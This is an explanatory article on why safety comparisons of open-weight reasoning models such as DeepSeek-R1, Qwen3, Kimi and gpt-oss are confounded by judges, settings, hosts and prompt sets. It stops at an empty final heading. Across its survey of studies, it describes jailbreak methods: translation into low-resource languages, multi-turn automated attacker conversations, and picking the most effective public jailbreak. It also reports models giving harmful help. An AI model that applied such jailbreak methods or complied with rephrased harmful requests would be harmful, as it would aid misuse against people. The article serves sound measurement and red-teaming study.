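# Confounds in comparing the safety of open reasoning models from different developers

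## What does a safety comparison between open reasoning models measure?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A reasoning model is trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Since January 2025, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China and OpenAI in the United States have released models that are both. Researchers have sent these models harmful requests, counted how often each one gave substantive help, and reported large differences between them.

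Comparisons usually report the count as one of two rates. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge (the person, rule or model that labels each response) marks as substantive harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a test counts the model as complying with, usually after the tester has reworded them to get past refusals. "Safety" in these comparisons mostly means a low value for one of these rates, which is much narrower than the word's everyday meaning.

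Both numbers come from a test with many settings, and research teams choose those settings differently. This can introduce confounds, which are differences between two tests, other than the one under study, that could produce the difference in their results.

### Five families from four developers

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, building it on its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, reason or refuse. Alibaba's Qwen team followed in March with *QwQ-32B*, which started from an older base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The same team then released Qwen3, a range of models of different sizes, on 29 April according to OSS Report, and claimed that even a 30-billion-parameter model in the range outperformed QwQ-32B. OpenAI released a pair of models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)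 describes how the company trained them.

Kimi is a line of models, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes the newest. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the release to 16 July 2026, while SemiAnalysis lists the open weights under 27 July, so a tester working between those dates would have had to use a hosted service.

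| Family | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | DeepSeek |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba (Qwen) | March 2025 | 32.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | Qwen |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 29 April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Apache 2.0 | Qwen, OSS Report |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 20.9 and 116.8 billion | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI |
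| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 License | Moonshot AI |

Most of the models that researchers tested in 2025 are no longer their developers' latest. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), after releasing V3.2 in December 2025 (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). Qwen3 has been followed by Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. Moonshot AI followed K2 (Chen, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*) with K2.6 (All Things How, *Kimi K2.6*) and then K3. OpenAI seems to be the exception. Its gpt-oss pair was a year old when *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), an August 2026 study of fifteen open-weight models, tested it alongside Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

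The developers report very different amounts of safety training, meaning training after pretraining that aims to make a model refuse or redirect harmful requests. OpenAI reports the most. It filtered harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data, then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Qwen lists four post-training stages for Qwen3, and the closest to safety training is the last, which has a general aim of correcting undesired behaviours. DeepSeek mentions aligning R1 with human preferences, but R1's model card has no safety section. OSAI Index, which grades how open AI releases are, found nothing in the R1 paper about the data used for pretraining or post-training. Moonshot AI's K3 card gives refusal counts only for closed rival models, as a caveat on their coding scores. For example, it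 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks. A company may have done safety training even if its model card has no safety section, and some developers have published safety results elsewhere.

### From request to label

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will help someone build a phishing website. To get from a one-sentence request to a label of "safe" or "unsafe", the tester has to make a series of choices, many of them by default, and two studies can differ on every one.

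Models with different weights can share a name. In *QwQ-32B*, Willison recalls trying an earlier QwQ in November 2024, which the local-model program Ollama later relabelled as a preview. DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025 as R1-0528. The original Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, lets users switch its reasoning trace on or off, while a later version supports only thinking mode, according to Qwen, so two papers can report results for "Qwen3-235B" from different models.

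Software then wraps the request in the chat template, the fixed markup the developer used to format conversations in training. OpenAI's harmony format labels each message with a role and puts the trace and the final answer in separate channels, and OpenAI warns that the models must be deployed correctly in this format to perform at their best. QwQ's template ends with a marker that opens the reasoning trace, so the model starts by working through the request. DeepSeek advised users to force the same marker on R1 because R1 sometimes left its trace empty, but withdrew the advice for R1-0528. A tester who runs the original R1 without the marker will therefore get some answers produced without reasoning, and won't be able to tell this from the final score.

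Studies can also differ in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. One study might use none, another might use "You are a helpful assistant", and a third might explicitly tell the model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek told R1 users to avoid a system prompt, but it supports one for R1-0528 and uses a short one in its own app, giving the assistant's name and the date. In gpt-oss, the system prompt also sets the reasoning effort, through a phrase such as "Reasoning: low", so a tester who replaces the system prompt can unintentionally change the length of the reasoning trace.

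Reasoning settings have no common scale across developers. QwQ always reasons. Testers can turn Qwen3's reasoning on or off in the template or with a tag in the prompt. Moonshot AI's K3 always reasons, with settings of low, high and max, and defaults to max. DeepSeek (2026) uses the same three labels for V4. "High" is the top setting in gpt-oss but the middle one in K3, so a table that reports both models "at high" compares settings that share a label but sit at different points on their scales.

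The tester has to choose sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. The recommended temperature for both R1 and QwQ is 0.6, while Moonshot AI ran its own K3 evaluations at 1.0. The program that runs the model also has a default temperature, which is 0.8 in Ollama, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). The model card may not settle the choice either, since it can contradict itself. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the Hugging Face user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for one Qwen3.6 model recommends different settings in two places. The tester also decides how many responses to draw per request and how long each can be. Length limits matter more for reasoning models than for ordinary chat models, because a tight limit can cut the response off in the middle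 of the trace, before there is a final answer to label.

Safety results can also depend on whose computer runs the model. A tester with enough hardware can download the weights and run them, but few have enough for a model of K3's size, so most will rent access from a host. Some hosts add a provider filter, which is software outside the model that blocks requests or answers. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* states that the company's Foundry service passes prompts and completions through its own content-safety classifiers by default. A phishing request sent there therefore tests R1-0528 together with the filter.

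Finally, the result depends on what the judge reads and what it counts as a successful attack. Microsoft warns that R1-0528's reasoning may contain more harmful content than its final response. OpenAI gives a similar warning in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), because it deliberately did not directly supervise the trace. A judge that reads both the trace and the answer may therefore mark a response unsafe when a judge that reads only the answer would pass it. Nguyen and colleagues tested different rules for success by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and sending them to three open-weight models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an average attack success rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when a Qwen3 model was instructed to check for refusal and score how specific and convincing the answer was. In a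 sample of 50 responses from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

In multi-turn tests, the models also receive different input. Qwen and OpenAI tell users to remove old reasoning traces from the conversation history, while Moonshot AI requires users to send K3's traces back in full. By the second turn of an attack, K3's input includes its earlier reasoning but gpt-oss's does not.

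### What the rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft Research, offer a way to identify which differences spoil a comparison. They argue that many published conclusions drawn from attack success rates (ASRs) rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements, and they use the example of a clinical trial to explain why.

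Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one. Three years later, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment superior is also a claim about patients outside it, and it requires a view of what counts as superior (side effects and cost might matter). The claim depends on the two survival rates in the wider patient population, which statisticians call estimands. The observed percentages are estimates of them. If the researchers had reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, enrolling more patients would not help, because the estimands would be survival rates over different periods. Readers would reject that comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find its equivalent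 in well-cited work on AI attacks. In one study, the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the rival attack had one.

For an ASR, the estimand depends on three things:

- a success criterion *s*, which gives 1 if a response to a request really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if not;
- a distribution *D* of harmful requests, from which the test set is supposed to be a sample;
- the conditions *C* of the test, which include the attacker's resources and information.

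The tested system also has a configuration, written φ, that covers the system prompt, temperature, length limit and similar settings. In the simplest case, with one response per request and no rewording, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*x*; φ), *x*) = 1 ], with *x* drawn from *D*,

where *L*(*x*; φ) is the response of model *L* to request *x*. What a study reports is something else, namely the average of *J*(*L*(*x*; φ), *x*) over the requests in its test set, with the judge *J* standing in for *s*.

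Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim. Most of the choices in the phishing example affect this condition. The unsafe rates of K3 at maximum effort and Qwen3 with its trace switched off are both legitimate quantities, but the difference between them does not show which family is safer. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its estimand. The judge has to apply the success criterion accurately, and equally so for every model, because a judge that misclassifies responses in one developer's style more often than another's will produce a gap between equally safe models.

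The requests can also be flawed, because some may not be harmful. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, based on the usage policies of large AI companies, includes a question about how to succeed on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts on political activities and judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, was counted as failing on 52% of the full set without any attack. On a set like that, a model that refuses everything looks safest, and part of the gap between two models reflects how readily each refuses ordinary questions.

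A precise criterion can still be a bad one. The group gives the example of a rule that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". They add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, and that this practice has drawn growing criticism.

Read strictly, the coherence condition would rule out nearly every comparison across these families, because no single configuration suits all of them. K3's reasoning trace can't be turned off, the original R1 came with advice against system prompts, and gpt-oss's effort level is set in the system prompt. I think most statisticians would agree that a looser reading is sensible.

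Two set-ups match well enough when their remaining differences could not plausibly produce the gap in results. An experiment can check this by changing one setting at a time, but readers can seldom do so from published numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often unclear how a paper's attack success rate (ASR) was computed, and that most mismatches cannot be corrected later without very detailed logs.

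### Behaviour and training are separate questions

A gap between two released models in a safety comparison can support the claim that one gives less help with harmful requests than the other, or the claim that one developer's safety training caused the difference.

Differences in test settings confound a comparison of how models behave. If a study ran K3 behind a filter and R1 without one, the filter might explain the gap in their results. Differences between base models don't confound this comparison, because the base model is part of what the developer released. Someone choosing a model to deploy has no reason to care whether gpt-oss refuses a request about pathogens because of its safety training or because OpenAI filtered that information out of the pretraining data.

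Differences in settings confound a comparison of developers' training, and so do differences in base models and pretraining data. OpenAI applied its safety training to a model with filtered pretraining data, while DeepSeek post-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base and QwQ was built on Qwen2.5-32B. Comparing the finished models is closer to an observational study in which each hospital treats only its own patients than to a clinical trial, where random assignment makes the groups alike before treatment.

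Comparing behaviour also requires deciding whether to run each model as its developer recommends or to run all of them with identical settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, which measured how honestly reasoning traces reflect the influences on an answer, sampled every model at its provider's defaults. Outside a separate analysis of effort, it pooled the responses from each model's available effort settings. This roughly reflects how people encounter the models, but it also means that the average for gpt-oss covers low, medium and high effort, while the average for DeepSeek V4 covers only high and max. Identical settings avoid this mismatch, but some models then run in a configuration their developer advised against.

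### When a gap survives

From here on, a gap between two models "survives" if it meets two conditions. The same model must still have the lower unsafe rate when the judge, prompt, sampling settings, reasoning setting or host changes. The gap must also be larger than both sampling noise (the variation from rerunning the same test) and plausible judge error.

Two hypothetical examples show why both conditions are necessary. Suppose one judge rates 40% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's as unsafe, while a second, equally defensible judge rates 12% and 9% as unsafe. Both judges find A less safe, but on a test of 100 requests the second judge's gap is only three responses, which a judge could easily mislabel. Now suppose the models differ by 30 points on several thousand requests, but their order flips when the tester turns off the reasoning trace. That gap is large and precisely measured,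 but it holds only under one reasoning setting.

If nobody has retested a safety gap on a different host, we don't know whether the gap depends on the host. Retests that change one setting at a time are also weaker evidence than they look, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects of judge, attack and model settings can compound. Even a gap that persists under every judge, prompt and host shows only that the models behave differently, and most of it could still come from what one developer left out of the pretraining data.

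## What gaps have been reported, and under what settings?

Some of the widest reported gaps are between OpenAI's gpt-oss and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In a September 2025 test, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the original Qwen3-235B with its reasoning trace switched on each gave harmful help on 30.0% of requests, compared with 1.7% for gpt-oss-120b at high effort. Other teams have tested some of the same models, and two teams' figures for R1-0528 under jailbreak attacks differ by more than 50 points.

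### gpt-oss against DeepSeek and Qwen3

The September figures come from *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), in which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University evaluated reasoning models on puzzles, coding, images and safety. To get harmful requests that developers were unlikely to have trained on, the team showed language models examples from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and had them write new ones. People then checked and edited these and kept 20 in each of six categories: chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and general harm.

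A second set tested jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The team built its 96 queries from tactics in WildTeaming, a published collection. The team scored all the responses with StrongREJECT, a rubric in which a judge decides whether the model refused and then rates how specific and convincing any answer was.

| Model | Direct requests (120) | Jailbreak queries (96) |
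|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking (April 2025) | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking (July 2025) | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, thinking | 5.8% | 4.2% |

On the direct requests, 30.0% is 36 of 120 responses and 1.7% is two. Every reported rate matches a whole number of responses out of 120 or 96. The team therefore seems to have scored one response per request as a success or a failure, although it describes running each problem four times. At low and medium effort, gpt-oss-120b scored within a point of its high-effort result.

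R1-0528 and the April Qwen3 tie at 30.0%, but they helped with different kinds of requests. R1-0528 helped with 15 of the 20 cybercrime requests and Qwen3 with 10, while Qwen3 helped more often with misinformation and with chemical and biological requests. Neither helped with any harassment requests. If the test had included more cybercrime requests, R1-0528 would have ranked as less safe than Qwen3, and more misinformation requests would have reversed that order.

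Which models wrote the 96 jailbreak queries could also affect the ranking. The FlagEval team had "state-of-the-art open-source LLMs" (large language models) write a pool of candidate queries, then removed off-topic ones with a small classifier and low-risk ones with another language model. The main text names none of these models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are obvious possibilities for the query writers, since both were leading open models in mid-2025, and an attack that Qwen3 wrote may work better on Qwen3 than on gpt-oss.

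The filtering of the queries is less worrying than their authorship. The team filtered them by how risky they were, not by how any model responded. Keeping only the queries that got past a particular model would have made that model score badly. gpt-oss also led by 28 points on the direct requests, which people had edited, so the authorship of the jailbreaks can't explain all of its advantage.

Cisco's security researchers also found gpt-oss safer than Qwen3 and DeepSeek, using different requests and smaller versions of two of the models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. They first sent each model 1,024 single messages, drawn at random from a private database of attacks. The attacks succeeded 6.35% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, 12.70% against Qwen3-32B and 18.07% against DeepSeek V3.1.

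Cisco then ran automated conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, played the attacker and adapted each message to the previous answer. The attack success rates rose to 39.66% for gpt-oss-20b, 79.65% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 86.18% for Qwen3-32B. Under each of the five conversation strategies Cisco tried, the rate was at most 43.26% for gpt-oss-20b and at least 71.48% for the other two models.

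There are several reasons to treat these figures as rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and scored the conversations, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may include false positives and negatives. Their definition of failure is also broader than harmful help, since it includes revealing a confidential system prompt. They report 499 conversations "across all models", which would be about 62 per model if taken literally, but they also describe 96 malicious goals with five strategies each, which would require 480 per model. With 62 conversations per model, the difference between DeepSeek and Qwen3 would be about four conversations.

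Cisco also sells the testing product it used and recommends buying protections of the kind it offers. This gives it a reason to emphasise how easily attacks succeed, although it's hard to see why that would favour gpt-oss over Qwen3. Cisco attributes the ranking to some developers putting more effort into safety, but this is a guess from their published documents. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the lowest conversation rate, at 25.86%, but a model that small might be bad at giving useful answers, harmful or not.

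### The US government's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a larger difference in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models.

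Of the four US models in NIST's evaluation (gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4), only gpt-oss has open weights. The other three run on their developers' services, where filters can block requests that the model itself would not refuse. NIST gives one jailbreak figure for the US group and none for gpt-oss alone, so the reported gap does not compare open models with each other.

If the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and it could have reached 32% only if the other three complied with none. Its gap to R1-0528 would then be at least 62 points. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the published figure gives no information about its rate.

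Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so a filter on that service could not have affected the DeepSeek results. Ticong also reports that DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful output in 95 to 100% of jailbreak tests and US models in 5 to 12%. NIST gives 94% for R1-0528, just below the DeepSeek range, so the two accounts may describe different measures, such as the rate of compliance and the amount of detail. If 5 to 12% is the spread across the four US models, gpt-oss was at 12% or below.

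The announcement is also political. It quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI "dominates", and CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate models from China. This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it may help explain why the headline compares DeepSeek with a US average instead of with gpt-oss, the only US model in the test that, like R1-0528, can be downloaded.

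CAISI has also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber skills, software engineering, science, mathematics and political censorship, but not harmful requests or jailbreaks. K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Those figures measure censorship, not whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

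CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai with US models and other Chinese models, including the newer Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. CAISI sent the models 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and a set of sensitive biology questions. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. CAISI ran Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 without added filters, but ran the US models with their filters on. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the biology questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the US models. CAISI also judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models.

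### Differences between versions of the same model

In the FlagEval results, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 depends mostly on which Qwen3 model the tester picks. On direct requests, the gap is 28 points for the April version of Qwen3-235B, 7.5 points for the July version and 4 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. The April and July versions have the same number of parameters and almost the same name, but the jailbreak rate is 63.5% for the April version and 17.7% for the July version.

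The Kimi line changed even more. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at institutes in Beijing, evaluated 22 models on risks ranging from privacy to loss of control over AI systems. The part closest to the other studies here covers six areas: privacy, illegal activity, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content including the protection of minors. The researchers sent the requests directly and then with five jailbreak methods. The ASRs for the relevant families were as follows.

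| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.67% | 8.80% |
| Qwen3-max (January 2026) | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

In each area, the rates for direct requests are multiples of two percentage points and the jailbreak rates are multiples of 0.4, which fits 50 requests per area and five attacks on each request. If so, jailbreaks succeeded in 270 of 1,500 attempts on Kimi-K2 and 11 of 1,500 on Kimi-K2.5. Of the 18 models with results in this part, only two of Anthropic's Claude models had a lower jailbreak rate than Kimi-K2.5. The same team sent the same requests to both Kimi models, so a difference in prompts can't explain the drop.

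A difference in reasoning might explain some of the drop between Kimi-K2 and K2.5. Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking as a separate model, which suggests that the row labelled Kimi-K2 describes a model without a reasoning trace. Tong and colleagues do not give K2.5's reasoning setting or the host of either model with these rates. The drop could come from new safety training, a reasoning trace, a filter on a hosted service or some mixture of them. The result is still one of the clearer comparisons in this literature of what users would have received.

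K2.5 also did not improve on direct science requests, where its average attack success rate (ASR) was 26.69%, slightly worse than K2's 24.27%. ASR rose from 19.3% to 28.2% in biology and from 8.9% to 24.7% in chemistry, but fell in medicine, pharmacy, physics and psychology. For someone worried about weapons, the increases in biology and chemistry matter more than the fall from 18.00% to 0.73%.

The science figures need caution too, because most models scored between 23% and 26% on the direct requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24.77% on these requests, compared with 0.00% on the direct general requests. On the pharmacy questions, five models from five developers had the same rate, 58.5%. Either the set probably contains questions that almost any model will answer, perhaps because they are harmless, or the judge probably labels ordinary pharmacy answers as successes.

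The jailbreak rates of DeepSeek's two V3.2 models differ by more than those of most pairs from different developers. V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, had a rate of 45.33%, compared with 9.60% for V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between capability and safety, but one pair is weak evidence, because DeepSeek could have given Speciale less safety training for reasons unrelated to capability. As with "Qwen3", a figure quoted for "DeepSeek V3.2" is ambiguous unless it specifies which model was tested.

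### A composite score and the effect of size

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, chosen from 24,750 in public datasets and balanced across six categories and three levels of risk. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each reasoning trace into short pieces, labelled them, and rated how risky and how usable the final answer was. Thirty-five people also labelled 100 samples each, and GPT-4o agreed with them 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the task.

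The study combines ten measures into two averages. The first, a risk exposure score, covers harmful content in the trace, the absence of an explicit refusal, and the risk and practical usability of the answer. The second, a safety awareness score, covers things like recognising harmful intent and steering towards a safe alternative. Overall safety is then

0.5 × (1 − risk exposure + safety awareness),

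with each score on a scale from 0 to 1 and higher totals meaning safer. The published results multiply everything by 100.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.42 overall, Qwen3-235B 54.02 and a model labelled "Kimi-thinking" 58.36. "Kimi-thinking" is Kimi-k1.5, which predates K2 and whose weights Moonshot AI did not release, so its score is weak evidence about the open Kimi models. The gaps are narrow, and the scores do not measure the rate of unsafe responses. One of the six measures in the safety awareness average is response complexity, which increases with response length, so a model can raise that average slightly by writing more.

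Size mattered more than developer in these results. Within Qwen3, overall safety was 37.08 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 76.41 for a 30-billion one, and 54.02 for the 235-billion one. Gao and colleagues found the 235-billion model riskier with thinking on than off. R1 looks worse than Qwen3-32B, which scored 69.82, but close to Qwen3-235B, which is closer to it in size. Chang and colleagues compared a 32-billion Qwen3 with a much larger DeepSeek model, so the gap they found is hard to attribute to the developers.

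### The settings behind the numbers

The table below gives each study's settings. "Unstated" means the study does not give the setting. "Not with results" means the study gives the setting, but not where it reports its rates.

| Study | Models in these families | Requests | Judge | System prompt | Temperature | Reasoning setting | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B (April, July), Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b | 120 direct, 96 jailbreak | StrongREJECT rubric; judge model not with results | Not with results | Copied from MathArena, a maths benchmark | Qwen3 on and off; gpt-oss low, medium, high | Official services for most; third parties for some DeepSeek runs |
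| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss-20b | 1,024 single messages; 96 goals in conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo for conversations; unstated for single messages | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | API or local; unstated which |
| NIST (September 2025) | R1, R1-0528, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss | Malicious requests; number not with results | Not with results | Not with results | Not with results | Not with results | Downloaded weights, according to Ticong |
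| Gao and colleagues | R1, eight sizes of Qwen3, Kimi-k1.5 | 1,128 direct | GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 3 and phrase matching for two measures | "Recommended settings" | "Recommended settings" | On | Downloaded weights; official interfaces for closed models |
| Tong and colleagues | Kimi-K2 and K2.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Speciale | Direct requests, then five jailbreak methods | Not with results | Not with results | Not with results | Not with results | Not with results |
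| CAISI (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | 30 cyber requests; biology set of unstated size | Unnamed model graders and keyword rubrics | Developer's advice for GLM-5.2 | Developer's advice for GLM-5.2 | Maximum for GLM-5.2 | Own servers for DeepSeek; unstated for Kimi |

Each study in the table uses a different prompt set, and the studies that name a judge each name a different one. Chang and colleagues leave out the most detail, including whether reasoning was switched on for Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3.1. Both models can run with or without reasoning, so another team could follow the published method and unknowingly test different behaviour.

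The FlagEval team used MathArena's settings, which are an odd choice for a safety test because they suit hard maths problems and nobody chose them with refusals in mind. One advantage is that the team didn't pick them to make any model look good.

CAISI's July 2026 set-up is the best documented of the six. CAISI explains which weights it ran, which safeguards it left on, and that results from the developers' own services might differ. But it describes the temperature, system prompt and thinking level only for GLM-5.2, the model under assessment, so readers have to assume that it treated Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 equivalently.

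### Where the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement about a single model concerns how often jailbreaks succeed against R1-0528. In evaluations published in the same month, the FlagEval team reported a success rate of 39.6% and CAISI reported 94%. The tests differed in nearly every setting, but the attacks themselves are probably the main reason for the gap. The FlagEval figure is an average over 96 queries that use many tactics, including weak ones. The CAISI figure is for one common technique, which CAISI may have chosen because it worked, so it is closer to what a person with a good jailbreak could expect.

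The original R1 did worse still in an earlier test. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent it 50 prompts and that it failed to block any of them. Fortune calls these common jailbreak prompts, while ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* describes them as a random selection from HarmBench, whose prompts are mostly plain harmful requests. The difference matters because FlagEval found that R1-0528 complied with only 30.0% of direct requests modelled on HarmBench. If Cisco reworded its prompts as jailbreaks, its 100% is close to CAISI's result. If it didn't, either DeepSeek made R1 much safer in the May 2025 revision or Cisco and FlagEval judged answers very differently.

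Reported jailbreak rates for later DeepSeek models show the same spread. Tong and colleagues measured a rate of 9.60% for V3.2. In *Security Stress Test*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI found that V4-Pro blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One of them was a public jailbreak developed for an earlier DeepSeek model. Tong and colleagues applied the same five methods to every model, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that would break one particular model, so the two results don't show that DeepSeek became ten times less safe between V3.2 and V4.

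The studies also disagree about direct requests, though by less. The FlagEval team measured 10.0% for the July 2025 non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B, while Tong and colleagues measured 0.67% for a model they call Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is probably the same model or a close relative. Much of the FlagEval figure comes from misinformation, where the model complied with 6 of 20 requests. Tong and colleagues recorded no successes in their misinformation category. The two teams may have defined harmful misinformation requests differently, or one judge may have been stricter.

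Two safety measures in FlagEval give conflicting results. Besides reporting StrongREJECT scores, FlagEval used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each reasoning model's answer contained enough detail for a harmful activity. On that check, the July version of Qwen3-235B looked worse than the April version, at 29.7% against 16.8%. On StrongREJECT, the July version looked much better, at 9.2% against 30.0%. Swapping the two versions' labels on one measure would make the results roughly agree, so a clerical error is possible. But Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 21.7% on one measure and 63.3% on the other, and a swap with a neighbouring row would not explain that difference.

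The order of DeepSeek and Qwen3 changes from test to test:

- On FlagEval's jailbreak queries, R1-0528 was safer than the April Qwen3-235B by 24 points and less safe than the July version by 22.
- In Cisco's single-message test, Qwen3-32B was safer than DeepSeek V3.1 by about 5 points. In the conversations, DeepSeek was safer by about 7.
- In *ForesightSafety Bench*, DeepSeek V3.2 was 0.8 points less safe than Qwen3-235B-Instruct under jailbreaks and 1.5 points safer than Qwen3-max.
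- In *SafeRBench*, Qwen3-235B was ahead of R1 by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale.

These results are not enough to rank the two developers. By contrast, gpt-oss had lower rates than DeepSeek and Qwen3 in both studies that report it separately, although its lead over Qwen3 ranges from about 4 points to more than 60, depending on the version and the attack.

### Developers' own figures and the missing comparisons

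OpenAI's published results agree only loosely with the outside tests. Chang and colleagues at Cisco write that their single-message failure rate for gpt-oss-20b, 6.35%, matches the jailbreak section of OpenAI's model card, from which they cite refusal rates between 0.960 and 0.982. Those refusal rates imply failure rates between 1.8% and 4.0%, so Cisco's rate is at least 1.5 times as high. The difference is small in absolute terms and could easily come from the prompts. Cisco's failure rate in conversations was 39.66%, about ten times OpenAI's upper figure, so the single-message agreement is a poor guide to how the model behaves under persistent attack.

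The same paper claims that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. The DeepSeek report it cites is from 2024 and describes V3, so the claim doesn't cover R1 or V3.1, the model Cisco tested. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives no refusal counts. Comparing these families on harmful requests therefore requires relying mainly on outside testers, with the settings listed above.

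None of the six studies reports rates for both a Kimi model and gpt-oss on the same requests. Kimi-K2.5's 0.73% and gpt-oss-120b's 0.0% come from different attacks and judges, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

None of the six studies tested QwQ-32B, so they don't show whether it is safer or less safe than R1, Kimi or gpt-oss. Qwen3-32B is similar in size and comes from the same developer, but QwQ's base model is the older Qwen2.5-32B. *SafeRBench* tested a 32-billion-parameter model with that base, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. It scored 42.06 for overall safety, compared with 69.82 for Qwen3-32B. Without a direct test, there is little reason to expect QwQ to score closer to one than the other.

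## How much of a gap can the judge create?

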